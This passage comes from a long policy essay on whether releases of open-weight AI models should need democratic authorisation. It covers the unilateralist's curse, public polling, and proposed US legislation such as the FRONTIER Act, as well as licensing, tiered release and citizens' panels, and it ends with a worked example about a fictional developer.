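| Chinese ministries | They can read the draft rules, but officials met companies in private | They could send comments until 15 November | No |

On the first two questions, the Chinese ministries did better with their draft than the White House did with its framework. The ministries published their text and gave people a month to respond, while the White House showed its framework only to companies. But Chinese citizens cannot vote out a government that ignores their comments. American voters can, though it is hard for them to judge officials on rules they have never read.

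Shareholders are a poor substitute for voters, because most people affected by a release own no shares in the company. Those who do own shares may still have no influence over the decision. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes, so the other shareholders together could not overrule a decision to publish Muse Spark or to keep it closed.

Rio de Janeiro is a partial exception, because an elected city government published its model and the city's voters can replace that government. But Rio built its model on Qwen weights that Alibaba had already decided to release, and nobody in Rio had a vote on that decision. The staff and patients of a hospital in Kenya likewise have no say in the release of an open model that the hospital depends on, or that someone uses to attack its computers. They don't vote in the United States or China, and no company has to consult them.

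## Why should such a decision be democratic, and what would that require?

Companies often describe open release as "democratising" AI, but a company can give everyone access to its model without giving anyone else a say in whether to publish it. The case for democratic oversight, such as approval by a legislature or agency, is about who makes that decision. That case is strongest for the few releases that could expose many people to serious harm, and such oversight requires much less public participation than critics of "democratic AI" usually have in mind.

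### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between wider use of AI, wider development, shared profits and shared governance. Open release mainly serves use and development. When Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion, its then chief executive, Emad Mostaque, argued that everyone needed to build AI for themselves, because nobody knew what was best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese".

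People can also share in a model's benefits without having a copy of it. Seger and colleagues give the example of a drug discovery system that someone could easily repurpose to find new toxins. A few approved researchers could run it under controlled conditions, and everyone could still get the medicines. To share profits, the paper discusses taxes and a "Windfall Clause", a binding promise by an AI company to donate a meaningful share of its profits if they exceed a threshold such as 1% of the world's economic output.

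Open release does least for governance. Mostaque also warned against letting "a centralised, unelected entity" control the most powerful technology in the world, but Stability AI was unelected too. The company gave up control over how people used the model, but it alone made the irreversible decision to publish it.

Seger and colleagues conclude that governance takes precedence over the other three meanings of AI democratization, because wider access is desirable only if the people it affects would want it. A democratic process might well restrict access, as countries do with some medicines. The paper recommends the term "broad accessibility" for simply making AI available to all.

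Researchers are often as vague about democratisation as companies are. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that used the term, and found that 75% stated no goal for democratisation and 59% did not explain what would bring it about. The stated goals were mostly access and use.

*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) calls democratic control of large language models illusory because designing and producing them takes so much expertise, organisation and energy. It compares them to nuclear power, which only powerful institutions can operate. The comparison is apt, but it supports the opposite conclusion, since public regulators decide whether a company may start a reactor even though hardly any citizen could run one.

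### The argument for public authorisation

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody may expose people to a grave and irreversible risk unless institutions that answer to those people have authorised it.
2. Some open releases expose people to such a risk.
3. Those releases therefore need authorisation from such institutions.

Many countries already apply something like the first premise to new drugs and to laboratories that handle dangerous germs. But they don't require officials to approve every risky act. A legislature authorises millions of drivers at once when it passes a traffic law. Similarly, a law could let developers publish any model below a certain level of ability and require officials to examine only the models above it.

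The United States has chosen not to restrict open release, but that choice only partly counts as democratic authorisation. The NTIA, an agency of an elected government, advised against restrictions in 2024, when open models could not write complete exploits without help. If the legislature has never considered the danger from models that can, it has not really accepted that danger on the public's behalf.

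The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Open releases are irreversible, but few are plausibly grave. GLM-5.3 is a serious candidate because of its hacking ability, but a small speech model is not. A release that adds little risk has less need for authorisation.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as grave. Testers can estimate the chance that a model will help someone kill thousands of people, but no test can settle whether a chance of one in ten thousand is acceptable. If the developer decides that, it is in effect authorising the release of its own model.

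### Refusing release has costs too

A government that blocks a release denies the benefits of an open model to people who may have had no say in the decision either. If exposing them to a risk requires public authorisation, perhaps denying them a benefit should too.

The usual answer is that refusal is easier to correct, because a government that wrongly blocks a model can allow it later. This is a good reason to take more care over approvals, but a later correction won't help a patient who has already died because a clinic couldn't afford a closed model.

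Another answer is that people have a stronger duty not to endanger others than to help them, so a company that keeps its weights private wrongs nobody. Someone who judges actions only by their results would reject this and compare the expected harm of release directly with the expected harm of refusal. Either way, an authority that considers the dangers of release should also consider the harm of refusing it.

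Companies also launch closed models without public authorisation, and a closed model can help with an attack before its developer notices. The first premise must therefore apply to these launches too. A government can still act after a closed launch, as the order against Anthropic showed, but the argument still doesn't support a policy that covers open models and ignores dangerous closed ones.

### Whose authorisation counts?

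Many people affected by a release live in countries that have no say over it. Political philosophers discuss such cases under the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray (2024) summarise in *The All-Affected Principle* as the idea that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it.

Goodin (2007) argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* that everyone a decision might affect has a claim to take part in it, because nobody can know whom it will affect until it is made. For a powerful open model, that is nearly everyone in the world. Goodin (2011) later argued in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets a vote, but there should be limits on what they can vote on.

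No worldwide electorate exists, and a country's institutions answer only to its own people. If the American government approved a model's release, Kenyans would have no more control over that decision than they have over a Chinese company's. They might benefit if American officials blocked a model that endangered both countries, but they might also lose access to a model they needed, as Anthropic's foreign customers did.

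A national government can still legitimately decide which risks its own citizens should bear, and it can take evidence from people abroad before deciding. But its authorisation is incomplete, and by this argument, full authorisation would require agreement between countries.

### Expertise, rights and abuse of power

Most voters know little about the safety of particular models. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge if a certain model was safe, and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion.

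Asking these people whether a model can write an exploit would be a bad idea. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed that the majority of a large group is very likely to be right if each member is more likely to be right than wrong and members err independently. If each member is more likely to be wrong, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

But the decision also depends on how much danger is worth accepting, for whose benefit, and who should bear it. Virologists and programmers have no special authority on these questions. An essay from Publix, a journalism centre in Berlin, similarly argues that good collective decisions about AI policy in general also need input about values. Experts should estimate the risk and representatives should set the limit, but these roles overlap in practice because experts choose which tests to run and how to treat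 uncertain results. They therefore have to disclose those choices.

A different objection is that publishing is a right, so even a well-informed majority should not restrict it. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the blogger Masley criticises what he calls "homogenizing democracy", which tries to discover the majority's true values and organise society around them, pushing minorities to go along. Goodin's limits on what people may vote on also lend support to this objection. Scientists and independent programmers share weights partly to communicate what they have found, and a majority's dislike of a model is no reason to stop them.

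The courts decide how far the law protects such publication. Morally, a right to publish does not usually include a right to put strangers in grave danger. But the right does put the burden of proof on whoever wants to block a release, and it is a good reason to review only the most dangerous models.

The most serious worry may be how a government would use the power to decide on releases. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, an American advocacy group, objects to the idea of government as things people choose to do together. Temporary coalitions run democratic governments and can force everyone else to obey. Officials could favour a political ally's company, or hold up a model because it produces criticism of them. American officials already have wide discretion and face weak court review, as the order against Anthropic shows.

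Leaving every decision to companies avoids this abuse but gives them the same kind of unchecked power. It makes more sense to limit the officials' power. They could more easily abuse a power to block models "in the public interest" than a power to block only those that exceed a published threshold on specific tests.

### Himmelreich's case against more participation

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposed the demand for more people to take part directly in more decisions about AI. He argued that the demand rests on weak grounds, duplicates existing governance, uses up resources in ways that create injustice, has moral blind spots, and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it.

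*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) explains the reasoning behind the charge of weak grounds. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs to be justified. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, and involvement in a shared system of cooperation could each justify it. Himmelreich thinks AI adds none of these. For example, a court that uses AI could already coerce people before it did so.

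Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They also argue that no one can separate the effects of an AI system from those of the society around it. This reply may apply too broadly, since people can't opt out of electricity either, and few conclude that citizens should help design power stations.

Open release gives a narrower and better reason for making the decision democratic. If a hospital loses its records in an attack that used a released hacking model, a patient who has never used AI suffers. The patient has a claim to protection because somebody else's decision created the danger, whether or not AI in general is coercive or pervasive.

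Oversight is also not redundant here, because neither the American nor the British institute could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 when they tested it. Himmelreich's alternative is to make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic, and he writes that the question is "not so much whether AI should be democratized but how". The authorisation argument is compatible with his proposal, because it requires accountable institutions rather than mass participation.

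Maas and Moreno Inglés also prefer representative groups to involving everyone, but they insist that participants have real power. They use Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which runs from manipulation through token consultation to citizen power. Real control would include the option to refuse a system altogether, which organisers often do not offer. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) reject eight sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but accept that democratisation may have drawbacks.

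### The unilateralist's curse

Letting each developer decide alone is also risky because a single misjudgment can lead to a harmful release, even if every developer is honest and public-spirited. Suppose ten developers each have a model that would do more harm than good if published, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one of them publishes. For n developers who each err with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

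In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem, in which the most optimistic agent effectively decides for everyone. In their model, each agent's estimate of an action's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the action's harm equals one standard deviation of that error, roughly the size of a typical mistake, there is an even chance that at least one of four agents will go ahead.

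The paper's examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859, expecting them to do "little harm". Many others could have introduced rabbits but had not. Their restraint made no difference once Austin's rabbits had multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 65% is an illustration, not a forecast. Developers often use similar tests, so they may all make the same mistake or all avoid it. In the extreme case where they always agree, the chance falls to 10%. Commercial pressure raises the chance by making each developer more likely to judge its own model safe.

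Developers could correct for the curse themselves by publishing only when the apparent benefit is large. In one version of the model, four agents should each require an estimated benefit of one standard deviation before acting. Developers could also agree to wait. In 1974, American microbiologists suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following February. Rival companies in two competing countries would find it much harder to agree to a pause.

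Bostrom and colleagues also suggest deferring to the law or to a majority vote. With national laws, the same problem arises between countries, because the most permissive country decides for the rest.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If ten agencies must all approve a release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a good one, they would together block about 65% of good releases. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can stop a resolution. Majority voting avoids both problems when voters' mistakes are independent.

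| Number of decision-makers, each wrong 10% of the time | Chance of a wrong result if any one can publish (or any one can block) | Chance of a wrong result under majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

The last column overstates how well real committees would do, because their members read the same reports and share blind spots. Still, having a single body decide by majority is much safer than requiring a long series of approvals or letting everyone decide for themselves.

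A vote among five companies would also avoid the unilateralist's curse, so the mathematics does not show that the deciding body should be democratic. Bostrom and colleagues raise two problems with such a vote. It would exclude everyone who bears the consequences. It would also exclude anyone who never developed the ability to act because they thought using it was a bad idea, which would leave unusually enthusiastic voters.

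Some historical cases also support acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues caution that people may remember successes better than failures, and that a wider public might have supported Ellsberg. The analogy with open release is weak in any case, because Ellsberg gave the public information about its own government, while a company that publishes weights gives everyone a tool and usually reveals no wrongdoing.

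### What the public thinks about open release

Pollsters have asked a lot about AI regulation but much less about open release. The clearest result is more than three years old. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* reports a September 2023 YouGov survey of 1,118 American voters, in which 47% opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it.

The institute campaigns for caution, and it simplified the question because it expected few respondents to know what weights are. Respondents also answered before models like DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 showed how strong and cheap an open model could be. In 2024 TIME reported that another of the institute's polls suggested voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI, but gave no figure.

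More recent surveys cover related questions. The technology industry group TechNet (2025) asked who should make AI policy, and the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) compares support for voluntary and compulsory review. Verasight asked about the government's power to stop a release.

| Survey of Americans | Question | Main answers |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet, November 2025 | Who should make decisions on AI policy? | Congress 49%, the president 17%, someone else 14% |
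| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Should government review of the most advanced models before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Should the federal government be able to block a system found to pose a risk? | Support 81%, oppose 19% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Who should have the final say in safety disputes? | Government 49%, companies 15%, not sure 35% |

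Few Americans want companies to make the final decision, but support for government control depends on how the question is asked. It fell from 81% to 49% when people could answer that they weren't sure and the question mentioned companies' disagreement. Many who would block a system "found to pose a risk" might hesitate if they heard that the model was free and their local hospital used it. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured careful development, but *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported little agreement on who should regulate it.

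Americans are also suspicious of rules that companies propose. In Verasight's survey, 43% thought such proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and only 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. This matters for open release because closed developers would gain from restrictions on it.

These polls suggest that voters would accept public oversight of powerful models. Polls can't replace that oversight, because respondents answer in seconds and don't have to justify their choice or live with its consequences. These polls also don't measure opinion in China or in the poorer countries that stand to gain from open models.

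### Five tests for a democratic procedure

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) proposes "Democracy Levels", a set of milestones for judging how democratic an organisation's decisions about AI are. It treats two early exercises in public involvement, Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, as promising first steps. Measuring democracy by degree is useful because any real procedure will do better on some tests than on others. For decisions on open release, five tests follow from the argument and the objections to it.

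The authority should publish its criteria before it applies them, and afterwards publicly explain each decision and the evidence for it. If it has to withhold details that would help an attacker, a court or a legislative committee should still see them.

The decision-makers should represent both the people a release would endanger and the people a refusal would hurt. A panel of developers and security officials would leave out most people in both groups. If the decision would greatly affect people in other countries, the authority should at least hear from them.

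**Competence.** The authority needs its own technical staff, access to the weights and enough time to test them. It should record the good models it blocked as well as the dangerous ones it let through, because an agency blamed only for disasters will refuse too many releases.

A developer should be able to appeal a refusal to an independent body. Officials should have a deadline, so that they cannot block a model by never answering. Members of the public also need a chance to challenge an approval before the model is published, because a later challenge could not undo the release.

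Voters or their elected representatives must be able to replace the people who decide and change the law they apply. Replacing officials cannot undo a bad approval, because the model will still be public. It can only make the next officials more careful, so the hearing, the published reasons and any appeal must all come before the weights are released.

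## Which procedures could put the decision under democratic control?

Legislatures can control open releases without voting on each model. They can set a threshold for an agency to apply, require a licence for every release, rely on independent evaluators, offer legal protection to developers who meet certain conditions, or let access widen in stages. The bills and drafts that circulated in the US Congress in 2026 combine some of these designs with an emergency power to stop dangerous models. That power works better for closed models than for open ones, because officials can't recall weights that a developer has already published.

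| Design | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | What appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The legislature draws the line and an agency applies it | A measurement, such as computing used or a test score | At once for models below the line | A court can check the agency's measurement |
| Licence | An agency, case by case | The developer's tests and the agency's own | Months, unless the law sets a deadline | The developer can go to a tribunal or court |
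| Certification | Private evaluators | The developer's records, staff and systems | At fixed intervals or before each release | The agency that supervises the evaluators can review their work |
| Safe harbour | The developer chooses whether to qualify | Tests and disclosures that the law lists | At the developer's own pace | A court decides if somebody disputes the protection |
| Tiered release | Whoever controls the step from one stage to the next | Tests, plus experience from the earlier stages | Months | The developer can contest a refusal at each stage |

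### Thresholds

Elected representatives can set a threshold that determines in advance which models need attention, and developers of all other models can publish without asking. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, bases its main threshold on computing power. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later training by the same developer. State laws on frontier models use the same figure, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

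Heavier duties depend on a company's finances over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The thresholds for a "very large" developer are $5 billion and $10 billion.

A threshold based on computing is easy to apply because a developer knows how much computing it has used before anyone tests the model. But computing is a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the threshold but not lower it. If a model trained with a tenth of the computing became just as dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

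The financial tiers also fit open models badly. A company that gives away its model's weights may never earn $5 billion, however dangerous the model is. It would make more sense to use computing power to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which need further review.

### A licence for each release

Under a licensing system, nobody may publish a covered model until an agency approves it. Drug regulators work this way. Licensing gives the best protection against an irreversible mistake, because the agency sees the evidence while it can still refuse.

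The main drawback is delay. The US drug regulator aims to review an ordinary new medicine in ten months. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than that, so foreign rivals could well publish a stronger model before a review of that length ended.

The number of applications could stay manageable because only the few models near the frontier would need a licence. The agency could license the original model and exempt fine-tuned versions unless they added a dangerous ability, so that a hospital could adapt a model to its own notes without needing permission.

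The law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed agency will let dangerous models through, but if it counts as refusal, officials can block a model by doing nothing. Passing late cases to an independent panel with its own short deadline would reduce both risks.

### Certification by independent evaluators

An agency that lacks the staff to examine every model can license private evaluators to do it. The FRONTIER Act would require every very large developer to hire a licensed evaluator. The evaluator would see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. It would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would correct any faults, and 30 days to publish the report with sensitive details removed.

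Evaluators who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, but they could not block it themselves.

The bill asks private evaluators to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is largely a question of values, which they should not settle. The agency would at least have to approve each evaluator's methods and could withdraw its licence. Accountability would be clearer if the agency published the acceptable level of risk and evaluators only measured whether a model exceeded it.

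Developers would also choose their own evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to be lenient. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this with rules on conflicts of interest. A draft bill by Anthropic, which Politico published in October, would not require evaluators to hold such licences. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft. Hashim also quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who warns that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

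The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. That would weaken the financial tie between evaluators and the companies they examine, which is probably the most useful change to this design.

Evaluators also need reliable methods. OpenAI's June regulatory blueprint relies on evaluations and audits, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the methods for these do not exist yet. The objection is weaker for tests of hacking, where British and American testers already get informative results, than for tests of a model's tendency to deceive its developer.

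### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from legal liability if they meet certain conditions. For example, a law could bar lawsuits against a developer over someone else's misuse of its model if the developer had tested the model properly and published the results. This would reward careful developers without stopping anyone from releasing a model. But a developer that expects no lawsuits, or that operates beyond the reach of American courts, has little reason to meet the conditions.

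The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026), an October paper from a conservative think tank, proposes a different kind of safe harbour. The leading American developers want protection from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they can work together against security threats such as the theft of their models. Under the proposal, they would get this protection if they promised to publish capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation.

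This is the only one of the five designs that would make companies publish more. It therefore addresses the harm to people who never get an open model, which safety reviewers easily overlook. It would also give American users an alternative to the Chinese models that many now depend on.

It would do little to control dangerous releases, though. Companies that did not want the antitrust protection could ignore the evaluations and publish anyway. The deal could also pressure evaluators, because a failed evaluation would disrupt a schedule that many customers were relying on. A legislature could adopt the plan as an incentive to publish, but it would still need another rule for models too dangerous to publish.

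### Tiered release

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, propose a tiered approach in which the evidence for a model's safety determines how open it may be. A developer might begin with a few outside testers, then offer the model as a closed service, then give the weights to approved researchers, and publish them only at the end.

Every step except the last can be reversed, so a mistake at an early stage does much less harm. The public also gets some of the benefits straight away, which it would not if the licence were refused. But experience with a closed service can be misleading, because its users know that the developer can watch them and close their accounts, and the safeguards are still working. Testers therefore also have to examine a version without safeguards before the last step.

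*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly proposes that American security, health and scientific agencies create a common scale of danger for frontier models in general, with required safeguards at each level. They would model it on the categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, which determine how securely a laboratory must contain a germ. Applied to open release, the scale could set a level above which a model's weights must stay private.

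Tiered release comes under democratic control only if someone other than the developer decides when to move to the next stage. Z.ai chose its own two-week delay for GLM-5.3. A law could instead set a minimum period for each stage and let an agency extend it if the agency publishes its reasons.

### What Congress is considering

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a 269-page draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reported that the draft dealt with open models partly by commissioning cybersecurity studies of them. LawAI writes that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos moved Trahan to support the legislation. Anyone can now download a model with nearly the same abilities, so it matters how the bill would handle the next such model.

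The version introduced in July would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. This means a risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days based on a preliminary judgement. A final order would last 90 days and require written findings, and renewing it would require new ones. Together, the first two orders could delay a release by up to 135 days.

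A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days and would get a decision within another 30. The Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could challenge the order itself in court only after the final order. The bill has no similar procedure for people who think the Secretary should have stopped a model but didn't.

The FRONTIER Act treats the release of weights as a form of deployment, so the Secretary could forbid it. But the developer only has to publish its risk report "before, or concurrently with" the release, so it could post the report and the weights together, leaving the Secretary no time to act. A developer whose weights had been stolen would have to tell the government within 72 hours. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that nearly all the American and international frameworks it examined required developers to protect their weights from unauthorised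 access. Deliberate publication gets much less attention, although the weights become public either way.

An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained on its answers. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.

The limits of 50 people and $1 billion make sense for an emergency power, but they don't fit the way a released hacking model would probably do harm. If criminals used one to break into 500 hospitals, at a cost of $3 million each, the damage would total $1.5 billion, but no single incident would come close to the limit. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that the bill's strongest provisions all depend on the definition that sets these limits.

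The definition also leaves room for argument about marginal risk. It covers weapons help that is "not publicly available", so a developer might claim that an earlier open model had already made such help public. Another clause excludes information available elsewhere, unless the source is another AI model. Congress should clarify whether the baseline includes older open models, because if it does, each release could make the next one easier to justify.

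Sponsors have since updated the bill. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* reported in November that the new version would add a federal Office of AI Security, broader incident reporting and penalties for near misses. None of the reported changes would require a waiting period before open release.

Neely (2026) reports in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* that Anthropic's leaked draft sets similar limits, allowing Commerce to seek a block only for an imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Commerce would need a federal court to issue the order, and the court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim reports that the judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects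 that the judge would not have to consider the harm of failing to block it.

Involving a judge has some merit. Officials faced little court review when they restricted Anthropic's models in June, and a judge could stop a government from punishing a company for political reasons. But under the draft bill, a developer could publish its weights before the court ruled on the petition. The draft would protect the public much better if publication had to wait for the ruling. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said it will revise the bill, but the announced change concerns the limits on state laws.

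In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government would be able to block certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) wrote in mid-September that no text had been published and that the extent of the government's power was still under discussion. Reports named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies whose models the bill would cover, which suggests that the negotiators were thinking mainly of closed models.

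Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft on 2 December. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes mandatory safety frameworks, outside checks, civil penalties and emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Under the proposal, states could adopt stricter rules.

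Critics say the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would require developers to get permission before publishing a model. The sponsors' announcement does not mention open weights or a licence. Maloy said companies should show they have "done their homework before those systems go into wide use", which could mean getting a licence or publishing a test report. If the critics are right, the Act would be the only one of these proposals to require official approval for open release.

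Another House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers. Unless the bill exempts such copies, it could effectively ban publishing the weights of any model it covers, even without mentioning open models.

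| Proposal | Status | Who could stop a model | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July, updated in November | Secretary of Commerce | Counts as deployment; July text requires a report but no waiting period |
| Senate draft | No published text by mid-September | The government, with details undecided | No rule announced |
| Anthropic's draft | Leaked in October, under revision | A federal court, if Commerce asks | No separate rule reported |
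| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 December | The government, in an emergency | Critics say publication would need permission |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July | Department of Homeland Security | Could make open release impossible for covered models |

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained that surprisingly little attention had gone to what Washington should do about open models. These proposals support that claim. One explanation, from Slater (2026) in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, is that lawmakers often assume one company makes a product, controls its distribution and can manage what happens afterwards. In California, open-source developers found provisions based on this assumption and persuaded legislators to change them without giving up the safety goals. Slater adds that this work takes technical and legal expertise.

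The most useful change to the FRONTIER Act would be a small one, under which developers of models above a threshold give the government 30 days' notice before publishing weights, along with test results for a version without safeguards. The Secretary could then use the emergency power before the weights are public, and most releases would go ahead after a month.

### What citizens' panels can add

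A citizens' panel can help determine how much danger people should accept in return for the benefits of open models, which none of these designs does. Organisers typically select members by lottery so that they resemble the population, give them balanced information and access to experts, and ask for their views only after they have discussed the subject. The members don't need to know anything about AI beforehand.

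Meta has run several such exercises, which it calls Community Forums. In one, held in October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss in small online groups how chatbots should behave. Majorities accepted chatbots that remember earlier conversations or seem human, as long as users know about it.

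The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, runs "alignment assemblies". In 2023, it and Anthropic asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's suggestions. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the most widely supported ideas into a set of principles, about half of which overlapped with Anthropic's existing ones, and trained an experimental model on them. That model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's principles and did equally well at language and mathematics.

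Both exercises were about how a chatbot should behave, and neither covered whether a company should publish a model's weights. The companies were also free to ignore the results, though Anthropic later added a principle on disability from the public's list to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

A panel can have more influence when a government runs it. In 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry, a partner of the Collective Intelligence Project, invited about 450 randomly selected citizens to discuss how to deal with deceptive content online. Later that year, the legislature passed a law requiring platforms to verify who pays for advertisements, a measure the participants had supported. The panel could not make law itself, but elected representatives acted on its advice.

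Panels would be a poor way to decide on individual models, because they take weeks or months to organise and the evidence may include details that would help an attacker. They would be more useful for setting the limits that an agency applies. An annual panel could consider, for example, how much extra risk of attacks on hospitals would be acceptable in return for giving clinics in poorer countries a cheap model. The law could require the agency to follow the panel's advice or publicly explain why it had not.

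Such a panel could also include people from countries that have no say over American or Chinese releases. Meta's forum shows that an international discussion is practical. The organisers would still have a lot of influence because they choose the questions and experts, so a developer should not run a panel on its own releases.

### One model under three procedures

Suppose a fictional company, Larch, wants to publish a model on 1 March. It has earned $400 million and spent $2 billion on AI development in three years, and it trained the model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Testers remove the model's safeguards and have it try to exploit 41 known browser flaws. It takes full control of the target computer in 12 cases, compared with 8 for the best open model and 20 for the best closed one. On 1 July, a foreign company will publish an equally capable model.

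Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, Larch counts as a large developer, but not a very large one. It must have a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and publish a report on the model, but it does not need a licensed evaluator. The Secretary could stop the release, but would need to hear about it in time and believe that the four extra successes created an imminent risk of catastrophe. Larch would most likely publish on 1 March.

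Now suppose Larch needs a licence, the agency has 60 days to decide, and the law forbids open release of any model that succeeds in more than 10 cases. The agency refuses on 30 April. Larch can appeal or publish a weaker version. Hospitals that wanted the full model have to do without it, and the refusal protects them from such attacks only until July, when the foreign model appears.

Under a tiered system, Larch launches the model as a closed service on 1 March and gives full access to the makers of widely used software, who use it to find and fix flaws. On 30 May, 90 days later, an agency checks how many of the serious flaws still need fixing. If few do, Larch publishes the weights. If many do, the agency can extend the period.

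| Procedure | Earliest likely publication | Benefit to defenders | Situation on 1 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | 1 March | No required head start | Larch's model has been public for four months |
| Licence with a fixed limit | None for the full model | Up to four months without an open model this capable, but no required access to it | The foreign model is public and Larch's is not |
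| Tiered release | 30 May | 90 days' use of the model before attackers can download it | Both models may be public, and defenders have had time to fix flaws |

The tiered system gives the best result here, provided software makers use the 90 days. The licence delays attackers for longer but helps defenders less. An agency could correct this by requiring Larch to give defenders access while its application is pending.

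The outcome under the FRONTIER Act also depends on facts that have little to do with danger. If Larch had trained an equally capable model with 8 × 10^25 operations, neither the reporting duties nor the emergency power would apply. If Larch had earned $6 billion and spent $12 billion, it would have needed a licensed evaluator, who could have alerted the Secretary before the release. An order served on 28 February, followed by a final order, could then have delayed publication until 13 July. The other two procedures depend on what the model can do, so they would treat it the same way in each case.

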